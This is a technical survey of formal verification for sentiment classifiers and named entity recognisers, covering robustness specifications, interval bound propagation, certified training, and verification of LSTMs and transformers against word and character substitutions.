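# Formal verification of sentiment classifiers and named entity recognisers: which properties can be checked today

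## What it means to verify a text classifier or an entity recogniser

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as required on every input in a stated set. Engineers have long applied it to hardware, network protocols and conventional software. They began applying it to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples, much more recently, and most of that work deals with images. Work on text began around 2019, when *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) verified small classifiers of film reviews and news stories against typing errors.

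Most of the text models that researchers have verified since then are also classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories, and they usually classify sentiment. Named entity recognisers, which find the names in a text and label the kind of thing each one refers to, have a more complicated output and have received far less attention.

### The two tasks

A sentiment classifier takes a whole text and returns one label. For "This was a good flight" the label should be positive.

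An entity recogniser returns a label for every token, a token being the unit into which the software cuts the text (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The labels are usually BIO tags: B for a token that begins a name, I for one that continues it, O for one outside any name. A suffix gives the type, such as PER for a person, LOC for a location or ORG for an organisation. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task*, which describes an early public competition in entity recognition, has this example:

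| Wolff | , | currently | a | journalist | in | Argentina | , | played | with | Del | Bosque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PER | O | O | O | O | O | B-LOC | O | O | O | B-PER | I-PER |

The tags yield three entities: the person Wolff, the location Argentina and the person Del Bosque. In that competition, an entity counted only if it matched the reference exactly, so a model that tagged "Del" as O and "Bosque" as B-PER would have received no credit for that name. Because one wrong tag can make a whole entity incorrect, a guarantee that covers most of the tags in a sentence may still not guarantee that its names are correctly recognised.

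Text classifiers and entity recognisers both represent each token as an embedding, which is a vector of numbers. The sentiment models in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), for example, started from vectors of 300 numbers per word. The network turns these vectors into a score for each label, and the model predicts the label with the highest score.

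The margin is the score of the predicted label minus the score of its strongest rival. If "positive" scores 2.1 and "negative" 0.4, the margin is 1.7. To follow what happens when the text changes, one fixes the label y that the original text received and writes

m(x) = s(x, y) − max s(x, k),

where s(x, k) is the score of label k on text x and the maximum runs over all labels other than y. As long as m(x) stays above zero, the label stays put.

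An entity recogniser that picks each tag separately has one such margin per token. With four entity types there are nine possible tags, so keeping all twelve tags of the Wolff sentence means winning 12 × 8 = 96 comparisons between scores. A two-label sentiment classifier has to win one. (Some recognisers score whole tag sequences together, and for those the margin has to compare sequences.)

### Writing down what to prove

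A specification is the exact statement to be proved. Its general form is "for every x in S, f(x) satisfies P", where f is the network, S is a set of inputs and P is a condition on the output. The guarantee covers only inputs in S. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call membership of S the precondition and P the postcondition.

Local robustness is the most studied specification. For a text with label y, it requires m(x) > 0 for every x in S, where S contains the text and every permitted variant of it. The property is local, so a proof for one review does not establish robustness for another.

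Proving that the classifier is right about every review anyone could write would be far better, but nobody can state that property formally because nobody can define the set of all positive reviews. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, contrasts this with Alan Turing's 1949 proof for a program that computes factorials, where Turing could compare the program with the mathematical definition of a factorial. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, adds that anyone who could precisely define the categories of an image classifier would probably not need a neural network to recognise them. The same applies to sentiment.

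Even the set of realistic inputs usually has no precise definition. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the common substitute, which is to take small regions around known data points. This is easy for images, where every pixel can vary by a small amount and each point in the resulting region is still an image. Text is discrete, so no word lies a tenth of the way from "good" to "great". *Beyond Red-Teaming*, a 2026 paper on formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, says verification is hard to extend to language because text lacks tractable neighbourhoods.

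The neighbourhood of a text therefore has to come from a rule about edits. Jia and colleagues gave every word a list of permitted substitutes and let S contain every combination of them. If a review has 20 words and each has five substitutes, there are six choices at each position, counting the original word, so S contains 6²⁰ sentences, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A machine that classified a million sentences per second would need about 116 years to check them all. For real film reviews in the IMDB collection, Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

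Listing every variant works only under a tight cap on the number of edits. Huang and colleagues allowed up to three typos in the sentence "you 've seen them a million times", each replacing a letter with one fixed neighbouring key. The sentence has 26 letters, which gives 26 variants with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all. Checking them all takes little work and amounts to a proof. But the largest count for any sentence in the same test set was 1,436,026, and for news stories Huang and colleagues could not complete the exhaustive check beyond two typos.

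A verifier has to treat any larger set of variants as a whole. The usual method encloses the vectors of all permitted variants in one continuous region and proves the property for the entire region, and therefore for every variant. The region also contains vectors that correspond to no sentence, which is part of a mismatch that researchers call the embedding gap.

### Four kinds of property

Keeping a label fixed under small edits is an invariance property: f(x′) = f(x) for every permitted variant x′ of x. The edits can include more than typos and synonyms. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested commercial sentiment services by swapping place names in tweets to airlines, for example San Jose for Denver, which should not change the sentiment. The late-2019 version of Google's service failed 20.8% of these tests. Some fairness requirements are also invariance properties,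 requiring the label to stay the same when a gender term is swapped.

A classifier can be invariant without being accurate. For example, one that labels every text positive is perfectly invariant but useless. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate guarantees that no permitted change alters the prediction.

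A directional property requires that a change to the text move the score in one direction or leave it unchanged. If someone adds "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, the score for positive sentiment should not rise. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 0.1, so the requirement is p(x′) ≤ p(x) + 0.1, where p is the positive score, x the original text and x′ the altered text. Google's service violated it in 34.6% of cases. Checking only the label would miss many such failures, because the score can rise a lot without changing the label. How to prove the property depends largely on whether x is fixed. If it is, p(x) is a known number and the verifier needs only an upper bound on p(x′). If x ranges over a set, the verifier has to analyse two runs of the network together and bound the difference between them.

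An entity recogniser should often be equivariant rather than invariant, meaning that its tags should change to match edits to the text. If "Yesterday" is added to the front of the sentence about Wolff, every tag should shift one place to the right. If "New Zealand" replaces "Argentina", one B-LOC should become B-LOC followed by I-LOC. Bollig defines equivariance for reorderings, where shuffling the inputs must shuffle the outputs in the same way. Language needs a looser version because word order carries meaning. For a particular edit T of the text, one specifies the matching edit T′ of the tags and requires f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)). Someone has to write T′ for each kind of edit, which is extra work that a sentiment specification does not require.

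Well-formedness concerns the output alone. In the BIO scheme an I-PER tag may follow only B-PER or another I-PER, so the sequence O, I-PER is illegal. In *iobes*, which describes a software library for reading such tags, Lester (2020) notes that a trained tagger is not guaranteed to obey these rules, and programs handle illegal sequences differently. In one example, a model tags the first and last words of "First National Bank" as parts of an organisation and the middle word as part of a miscellaneous name. One widely used scoring script reads three separate entities from these tags, while another toolkit ignores the illegal middle tag and recovers the correct single entity. *Diffusion-MF* (2026) gives an example from a scheme that also marks the end of each name. A model tags "John Jr." as the beginning and middle of a person but never marks the end, and the evaluation discards the fragment.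 Even human annotation contains such errors, and *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), a standardised collection of entity datasets in more than 50 languages, needed a repair step for them.

Well-formedness is also the easiest of the four to guarantee. As Lester notes, a program can mask the scores of illegal transitions so that the model never selects them. The output is then legal for every possible text, without any analysis of the network, although it may still be wrong.

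### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to settle whether the one satisfies the other. There are three possible answers. "Proved" means that the property holds throughout S. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, a specific input in S whose output violates P. "Unknown" means that the verifier established neither. (The vocabulary varies. In the convention that Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe, a verifier that returns "true" has found a counterexample, because the query asks whether a bad input exists.)

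A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample for every question. Checking all 2,951 variants of a sentence is both sound and complete. Most verifiers that can handle larger sets of texts give up completeness for speed.

"Unknown" does not mean "unsafe". Suppose a network's margin is a − b + 0.5, where a and b are internal values that always equal each other and lie between 0 and 1. The true margin is then 0.5 on every input. A fast verifier that records only the range of each value loses the fact that a and b are equal, so it computes a margin between −0.5 and 1.5. Because the lower limit is below zero, the verifier returns "unknown", although no counterexample exists. Jia and colleagues make the general point that their method computes a set containing all the real outcomes and possibly others.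 If everything in that set is acceptable, the model is robust. Otherwise the question stays open, as it does when a complete verifier runs out of time.

A false proof is much more serious than an "unknown" result. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the annual competition for verification tools awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for an incorrect result. They also note that soundness itself is limited, because many algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, while a computer running the network rounds its results. A case very close to the boundary can therefore come out differently in practice.

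Soundness also does not protect against a badly chosen S. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, lists this as a separate way for a guarantee to fail, in which the proof is valid but the region it covers leaves out most of the manipulations that matter. For example, a certificate against synonym substitution does not cover attacks that insert whole sentences.

### Proofs, probabilistic certificates and tests

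The suites of Ribeiro and colleagues test a model by running it on chosen examples and counting failures. Such tests take little computation, they work on commercial systems whose internals are secret, and each failure they find is real. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. If a tester draws 5,000 variants at random from the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ in the 20-word example and the model gets all of them right, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of the variants fail. An adversary needs only one failing variant, and this bound still allows about two trillion.

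A targeted search for failures, called an adversarial attack, finds more of them than random sampling but can still miss some. Huang and colleagues trained a character-level sentiment model to resist one such attack, HotFlip, and then ran the attack against it with up to three typos per sentence. The model still classified 74.9% of the test sentences correctly. When they checked every possible variant, the figure fell to 25.8%. So for nearly half of the test sentences, the attack had missed typos that changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. One missed typo, "sern" for "seen", turned a negative prediction into a positive one.

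When checking every variant is infeasible, the true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because a sound verifier can fail to prove robustness that holds, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound because an attack can miss failures. A wide gap between them may come from a weak attack, a loose verifier or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the two numbers alone.

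A probabilistic certificate falls between a proof and a test. It usually comes from randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. If one label wins by enough, a statistical argument shows that no permitted change to the input could overturn the result. Unlike a test, this covers the whole set S, but with a small chance of error, so Casadio and colleagues do not count the method as sound. In the text studies they tabulate, the number of copies per input ranges from 5,000 to 30,050, and the maximum accepted probability of issuing a false certificate for each input ranges from 0.05 down to 0.001. The guarantee applies only to the result of the vote, not to the output of the underlying network when it is run once per text.

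## Proving that a sentiment label survives word and character swaps

In 2019 two groups produced the first proofs that a neural text classifier's label survives word or character swaps. Huang and colleagues, at DeepMind and University College London, capped the number of swaps and worked on single sentences from film reviews and on short news stories. Jia and colleagues, at Stanford, let every word of a full-length review change at once. Both groups used interval bound propagation, which several members of the DeepMind group had earlier applied to image classifiers. Both found that the method proved very little about a network unless they had trained the network for it.

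### Pushing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value inside the network. It starts with limits on the input vectors and computes each layer's limits from those of the previous layer, until it reaches the scores.

Two rules are enough to compute the limits for a simple network. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight, and the lower limit uses the reverse. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the output limits are the function's values at the two input limits.

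Suppose that a review consists of the single word "great", with the vector (2, 0), and that the only permitted substitute is "fine", with the vector (1, 0.5). The smallest box around both words is [1, 2] × [0, 0.5], so x1 lies between 1 and 2, and x2 between 0 and 0.5. The network computes two hidden values from them:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The difference x1 − x2 is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 is at least 0 and at most 1.5. Neither can be negative, so ReLU leaves both unchanged. Therefore h1 lies in [0.5, 2] and h2 lies in [0, 1.5].

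The margin, h1 − 0.25·h2, is at least 0.5 − 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.125. This is above zero, which proves that the label stays the same for both words and every other point in the box.

If the margin is h1 − 0.5·h2 instead, the lower limit becomes 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and the verifier has to return "unknown" even though the label is safe. The margin is 1.5 for "great" and 0.25 for "fine", and 0.25 is also the true minimum over the whole box. The computed limit is too low because it combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2. No input produces both, since h1 reaches 0.5 only when x1 is 1 and h2 reaches 1.5 only when x1 is 2.

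### Turning the bounds into a training loss

Both 2019 papers changed the network so that a loose verifier suffices, rather than making the verifier tighter.

If the margin in the example is h1 − w·h2, its true minimum over the box is 0.5 − 0.5w for any w between 0 and 1, so the label is safe whenever w is below 1. The interval bound is 0.5 − 1.5w, which is positive only when w is below 1/3. A network with w between 1/3 and 1 is therefore robust, but interval bounds cannot prove it unless training pushes w below 1/3.

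Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the correct label scores well above the others. Certified training adds a second loss, computed from the worst scores the bounds allow, with the correct label at its lower limit and every other label at its upper limit. With the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) for a margin m, the example with w = 0.5 has an ordinary loss of 0.20 on "great" and a worst-case loss of 0.83. Lowering w to 0.25 cuts the worst-case loss to 0.63. The bounds come from simple arithmetic, so the usual training algorithm can compute how each weight affects them.

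The total loss is a weighted average,

L = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss).

Huang and colleagues started at κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowered κ to 0.25. Jia and colleagues also shifted the weight gradually towards the worst case, while growing the boxes from single points to full size. When they used full-size boxes from the start, their convolutional network's certified accuracy was 5 points lower.

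### Up to three swaps in a sentence

Huang and colleagues used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which has 1,821 test sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and AG News, which has 7,600 test stories in four categories. They took synonym pairs from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and filtered them by part-of-speech tag. For typos, they again replaced characters with those on neighbouring keys.

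The networks were small even for 2019. The word-level model had one convolutional layer, with 100 filters applied to every five consecutive words, followed by ReLU, an average over all positions and a final linear layer. Each word was represented by 300 numbers, so the filters had 5 × 300 × 100 = 150,000 weights. The character-level models were similar, but the one for AG News had two more layers of 100 units.

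A plain box is too loose for this task, because a box around all variants of a sentence with up to three swaps also contains the sentences in which every word has changed. Huang and colleagues used a tighter shape, a simplex. Let x be the vector of the original sentence and p and q the vectors of two variants with one swap each, at different positions. The variant with both swaps is x + (p − x) + (q − x), which is the midpoint between x + 2(p − x) and x + 2(q − x). Moving every single-swap variant twice as far from x therefore gives points that, together with x, span a region containing all the double swaps. For δ swaps, the method multiplies the distances by δ. The number of corners does not grow with δ, and no SST test sentence had more than 49 variants with a single synonym swap.

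The verifier sends each corner through the first layer and records the lowest and highest value of every unit. It then uses ordinary interval arithmetic for the later layers. Huang and colleagues say this takes as much computation as two runs of the network per sentence, for any number of swaps.

They compared this training method with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which adds examples generated by an attack (here HotFlip) to the training data. The table gives percentages of test texts, with up to three swaps on SST and up to two on AG News.

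| Test set and swaps | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Correct on every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| SST, typos | adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| SST, typos | certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, synonyms | ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| SST, synonyms | adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| SST, synonyms | certified | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 |
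| AG News, typos | ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| AG News, typos | adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AG News, typos | certified | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

The last column comes from running the network on every variant, so it is the exact robust accuracy. Interval bounds verified nearly as many texts as this exhaustive check did for the networks with certified training, but they were very loose for the others.

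The benefit of certified training depends heavily on the kind of swap. Against typos on SST, it nearly tripled exact robust accuracy compared with adversarial training but lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points. Against synonyms, it raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3. Each sentence had far fewer synonym variants, at most 5,136, so an attack was more likely to find the ones the model misclassified, and ordinary training left fewer of those.

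The bounds are also loose when a word and its synonym have distant vectors, because the region between them is large. Huang and colleagues tried "counter-fitted" vectors, which other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. With these vectors, interval bounds could verify up to 33.2% more examples, even for a network with ordinary training, though clean accuracy fell slightly.

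### Every word at once

Jia and colleagues built each word's list of substitutes from up to eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted vector space. At test time they also used a language model, a program that estimates how probable a text is, to discard swaps that made the sentence much less plausible. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which reused these lists but capped the number of swaps, gives the threshold for discarding a swap as a drop of more than 5.0 in the sentence's log-likelihood.

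With no cap on the number of swapped words, a separate box for each word is a natural choice, because every combination of permitted words is in S. The boxes still contain a lot of empty space if the synonyms' vectors lie along a diagonal. Jia and colleagues therefore added a layer that transforms each word's vector before the verifier draws the box, and trained it with the rest of the model so that it could learn to arrange synonyms compactly. Without this layer, the convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

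They trained three models on the IMDB film reviews: one that averages the word vectors (a "bag of words"), a convolutional network and an LSTM, a type of network that reads the text word by word. All three ended in a small classifier with 100 hidden units. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly changes and recombines them. On 1,000 test reviews the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy were as follows, in per cent:

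| Model | Ordinary training: attack / certified | Data augmentation: attack / certified | Certified training: attack / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| Convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |

Data augmentation adds random variants of each review to the training data. Its benefit is hard to judge from these figures because the convolutional network's robust accuracy with augmentation could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. With certified training, it is between 74.2% and 75.0%.

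Clean accuracy for the convolutional network fell from 89% to 81%. The certified network reached only 86% on its training data, less than the ordinary network scored on unseen reviews. Making the certified network deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggested that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

The attack mostly fooled the certified network on reviews where its confidence was already low. Before the attack, the certified network had more than 70% confidence in the correct label for only 14% of the reviews on which it was fooled, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. The attack also either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed altogether, so many small changes no longer combined to cause an error.

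Certified training took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews then took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

### Why recurrent networks are harder

The LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy of the three. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which updates an internal state after each word and classifies the text from those states. It therefore repeats the same calculation 200 times for a 200-word review, and slack in the bounds at one word carries over to the next.

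The update itself also causes trouble. An LSTM stores information in a cell state c and computes

c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t),

where f, the forget gate, sets how much of the old state to keep, g is the new information and i, the input gate, sets how much of it to let in. All three depend on the current word and on the previous output, so the verifier has to multiply uncertain quantities by each other. Jia and colleagues bounded a product by computing it at the four combinations of limits and taking the smallest and largest result.

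Suppose c starts in [0.4, 0.6], and at every step f lies in [0.8, 0.9], i in [0.5, 0.6] and g in [0.2, 0.4]. The interval for c is [0.42, 0.78] after one step, [0.436, 0.942] after two and about [0.45, 1.09] after three. Its width has more than tripled, from 0.2 to 0.64. Some of that growth may be real, but the rest arises because the method treats f, i, g and the old state as varying independently, although the same words determine all of them.

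*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) replaced the intervals with linear relaxation. It enclosed each gate product between two planes, one above and one below, which it found by numerical optimisation. It then substituted these bounds backwards from the output to the input to bound each score between two linear functions of the word vectors. These functions can be used to check whether the label holds for all vectors within a distance ε of the original ones, and a binary search finds the largest ε that passes this check.

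This was the first method with guarantees for LSTMs in general, but its bounds still weakened as sequences got longer. On images of handwritten digits processed in 4 steps, the average certified radius was 0.0202, while the smallest change an attack found averaged 0.2546, about 13 times as much. With 14 steps, the figures were 0.0099 and 0.3148, a factor of about 32. A weak attack could account for part of the gap. Computing a thousand certificates took 4 hours for the short sequences and a day for the long ones, on a server with 16 graphics processors.

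In the text experiment in *POPQORN*, the model classified questions by the kind of answer they call for. Ko and colleagues computed a separate radius for each word and found that the most sensitive words, those with the smallest radii, were often ones you would expect to matter for the classification. In a question about a place, for example, "mountain" was among the three most sensitive words.

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses zonotopes, which record how quantities vary together. In the "great" and "fine" example, x1 = 1.5 + 0.5a and x2 = 0.25 + 0.25b, where a and b each range from −1 to 1. Then h1 = 1.25 + 0.5a − 0.25b and h2 = 0.75 + 0.5a + 0.25b, so the margin h1 − 0.5·h2 is 0.875 + 0.25a − 0.375b. Its minimum is 0.875 − 0.25 − 0.375 = 0.25, which is the exact answer, whereas intervals gave −0.25. The zonotope bound is tighter because h1 and h2 share the term 0.5a, part of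 which cancels in the subtraction.

Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly but must approximate curved functions and products. Du and colleagues approximated a gate and the value it multiplies as one function. When they instead approximated the two separately and multiplied the results, the average certified radius of a one-layer LSTM on the digit data fell from 0.0187 to 0.0132.

Du and colleagues also tested sentiment analysis on RT, a collection of film reviews. A simple recurrent network without gates had an average certified radius of 0.0207, compared with 0.0080 for an LSTM. They suspected that the LSTM's gate products explained the difference. Their method certified the simple network in 0.67 hours, while *POPQORN* took 22.37 hours. For the LSTM, *POPQORN* needed more than a day to certify a single word.

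A radius of 0.0080 around one word's vector guarantees the label for every vector within that distance, but the method does not ensure that any other word's vector is that close. To get a guarantee about synonyms, one has to list them and check that the region contains their vectors.

### Duplicated and deleted words

In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) let the user program the text edits to certify against. They used a small language from *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020), a method that trains convolutional networks against such edits but cannot certify their robustness. Each transformation has a match condition, a set of replacements and a limit on how often it may apply. For example, a user can specify "delete 'to' or 'the', at most once" or "replace 'movie'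 with 'film' or 'movies', at most once".

Deletions and duplications break the methods above because they shift all the later words. The fourth word of the original may be the third or fifth word of the variant, so there is no longer one box per position.

Zhang and colleagues' verifier, ARC, relies on the fact that an LSTM reads from left to right. Variants that begin with the same words share the same state until they diverge, so ARC can compute that state once and store it. It keeps a table with an entry for each combination of position in the original text and edits applied so far. Each entry is a box that contains the LSTM's state for every variant that matches that combination.

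The two transformations above allow nine versions of "to the movie", counting the original. If the only edit to the first two words is a deletion, the text so far is either "to" or "the", and the verifier encloses the two resulting LSTM states in a single box. It then passes that box and the box for the next word through the LSTM. At the end it has four boxes: one for no edits, one for a deletion, one for a substitution and one for both. If the label is correct throughout all four boxes, it is correct for all nine texts.

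This method is hardly needed for nine texts, but its work grows only in proportion to the length of the text as long as the limits on edits stay fixed. With up to two deletions and two synonyms, there are nine combinations of edits to track at each word, however many variants they produce. Combining the variants' states in one box loses precision, however. If one variant leads to a state in [1, 2] and another to a state in [10, 12], the joint box is [1, 12], most of which no variant can reach.

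Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the two-label version of SST, allowing up to two edits of each kind. A "stop word" is a common word such as "and" or "of". The figures are percentages.

| Permitted edits | Training | Clean | HotFlip | Certified | Every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete stop words, swap synonyms | ordinary | 84.6 | 71.9 | 4.6 | 68.9 |
| Delete stop words, swap synonyms | adversarial | 84.0 | 78.7 | 4.3 | 74.6 |
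| Delete stop words, swap synonyms | ARC | 82.5 | 77.8 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| Duplicate words, swap synonyms | ordinary | 84.6 | 64.0 | 0.5 | 55.1 |
| Duplicate words, swap synonyms | adversarial | 82.5 | 75.9 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| Duplicate words, swap synonyms | ARC | 80.2 | 70.0 | 55.4 | 64.0 |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | ordinary | 84.6 | 73.7 | 1.2 | 65.2 |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | adversarial | 84.4 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 68.7 |
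| Delete stop words, duplicate words | ARC | 82.6 | 78.6 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The adversarial rows show that a classifier can be robust even when this is hard to certify. With duplications and synonyms, the adversarially trained LSTM was correct on every variant of 62.0% of the sentences, but the verifier could not prove this for any of them. ARC training raised the share by only 2 points, to 64.0%, but it allowed the verifier to prove robustness for most of those sentences.

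ARC was also much faster than *POPQORN*. On the first 100 SST sentences, with up to three synonym swaps, ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and *POPQORN* took 12.7 minutes. On a network trained with ARC, ARC certified 67% of the sentences and *POPQORN* certified 22%, though *POPQORN* crashed on 45%. On a network with ordinary training, ARC certified 5% and *POPQORN* 28%. *POPQORN*'s linear bounds are generally tighter, but the first network had been trained to suit ARC's interval bounds.

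Zhang and colleagues also tested on IMDB, using Jia and colleagues' setup. For up to two synonym swaps, their LSTM, trained with ARC, had 86.3% clean and 71.0% certified accuracy, against 76.8% and 64.8% for one trained by the 2019 method. The 2019 method trains for any number of swaps, which is a harder problem. A third LSTM, trained with other researchers' method that was not designed for certification, was correct on every variant of 80.8% of the reviews, compared with 78.2% for the ARC model, but its certified accuracy was zero.

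### Is every listed synonym a synonym?

All these guarantees apply to swaps from lists that a program compiled, and some of the entries are doubtful. Jia and colleagues illustrate their method by changing "best" to "better", which weakens the praise. One swap in Huang and colleagues' experiments replaces "loudly" with "aloud" in a description of a film that "fails loudly in execution". Zhang and colleagues present "this becomes pretty pretty dicey material" as a variant of "this is pretty dicey material".

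Small shifts in meaning can also accumulate. Jia and colleagues considered a model that treats all neighbouring words as the same word. They found that links from neighbour to neighbour joined 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their actual specification avoids such chains because each word may change only once, into a neighbour of the original.

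Some evidence supports the lists. Jia and colleagues adapted theirs from Alzantot and colleagues (2018), who asked people to judge altered texts and found that the texts kept their original label and remained similar to the originals. But those people judged only texts that an attack had produced, whereas the certificates cover all combinations of swaps. Swaps that are harmless individually may not be harmless together, and people can judge only a tiny sample of the combinations.

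A certificate covers only the swaps on its list, though the same method can be run on a better list. If the list wrongly includes a swap that changes the meaning, the proof still holds for the sensible swaps, because it covers every swap listed. However, certified training on that list pushes the model to ignore a real difference in meaning, and the verifier may reject a model that responds to the difference correctly. This may explain some of the lost clean accuracy, though none of these experiments separates it from the effect of loose bounds.

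A missing entry is worse for anyone relying on the certificate, because it leaves a legitimate rewording uncovered. In the lists of Jia and colleagues, 24,389 words, nearly half of the vocabulary, had no substitutes. A certificate for a review made up of such words would cover only the review itself. Synonym lists also don't cover changes such as adding "not", which need a separate specification.

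The choice of list can also move the headline number. ARC certified 71.0% of IMDB reviews against two swaps from Jia and colleagues' list, and 79.6% when Zhang and colleagues switched to the list and experimental setup of SAFER, a randomised smoothing method. It is therefore risky to compare certified accuracies across papers unless the lists match. (SAFER itself reached 86.7% in that comparison, with probabilistic certificates.)

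### Successors

These networks are dated now. In 2026, few people would build a sentiment classifier from one convolutional layer or a small LSTM when they could use a transformer. A transformer's attention layers multiply uncertain quantities by each other even more than an LSTM's gates do. Work on word substitution has continued, however, and some of it tries to replace interval propagation.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) introduced the growth bound matrix, which is meant to make a model more robust by limiting how strongly its output can respond to a change in its input. Its successor, *S-GBT* (2026), also limits how much the model's gradients vary when the input changes. If the slope of the margin cannot change much within a region, the margin and slope at the original text limit how low the margin can fall anywhere in that region.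 *S-GBT* reports significantly better certified robustness on several datasets and criticises ARC for becoming less effective as the number of permitted substitutions grows. Zhang and colleagues had seen some of this themselves when they kept one network fixed and raised the limits on edits. The certified share fell from 55.4%, but was still 41.7% in a much larger space.

*CluCERT* (2025) applies randomised smoothing to large language models. It keeps a random selection of s words out of n and classifies the text from those. If an adversary has changed d words, the chance that the selection contains none of them is

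C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With 20 words, two of them changed and five kept, that is 8,568 / 15,504, or about 55%. In those cases the classifier receives exactly what it would have received from the original text, so the adversary can influence only the other 45%. This argument needs no access to the inside of the model, which is why it can reach systems far too large for interval bounds. The full bound also contains a factor for how well predictions survive rewording that preserves meaning, and *CluCERT* estimates that factor from the model's own votes, so the resulting guarantee depends on the estimate.

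In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) split the intervals of a recurrent network's hidden values into pieces and bound each piece separately. Splitting also works on the inputs of the "great" and "fine" example. With the range of x1 cut into thirds, plain intervals give lower limits of about 0.08, 0.25 and 0.42 for the margin they could not settle before. All three are positive, so the label is proved safe. Splitting at every word would create too many cases, so Lin and Hong rank the time steps by their influence on the result and split only at the most influential ones. Their method verified more cases than methods without splitting, but they tested it on images and pen strokes, not text.

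## Bounding a transformer sentiment classifier

A transformer processes all the words of a sentence at once, and each of its layers updates every word's vector with information from the other words. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first method for proving such a network robust. Later verifiers, including DeepT (2021) and BuFFeT (2026), addressed the same kind of task, so we can track how much the proofs have improved.

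In the basic version of the task, a small transformer labels a sentence from SST or from Yelp customer reviews as positive or negative. The verifier lets one word's vector move by up to a distance ε in any direction, holds the other words fixed, and tries to prove that the label stays the same. As in *POPQORN* and *Cert-RNN*, the result is a certified radius, the largest ε for which the proof succeeds.

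### Why attention is hard to bound

Attention is the part of a transformer that passes information between words. From each word's current vector it computes three new ones, a query q, a key k and a value v, using weighted sums. The score of word j for word i is

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d,

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and d is the number of entries. A function called softmax turns the scores for word i into positive weights that add up to 1:

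w(i, j) = e^s(i, j) / (e^s(i, 1) + … + e^s(i, n)).

The new vector for word i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

When a word's vector is uncertain, so are its query, key and value, and the verifier has to multiply uncertain numbers together. LSTM gates raise the same difficulty on a much smaller scale. Shi and colleagues' transformers had vectors of 256 numbers, so scoring every pair of words in a 20-word sentence takes 20 × 20 × 256 = 102,400 products per layer. Multiplying the attention weights by the values takes another 102,400. Shi and colleagues considered *POPQORN*'s numerical search for planes too inefficient for so many products.

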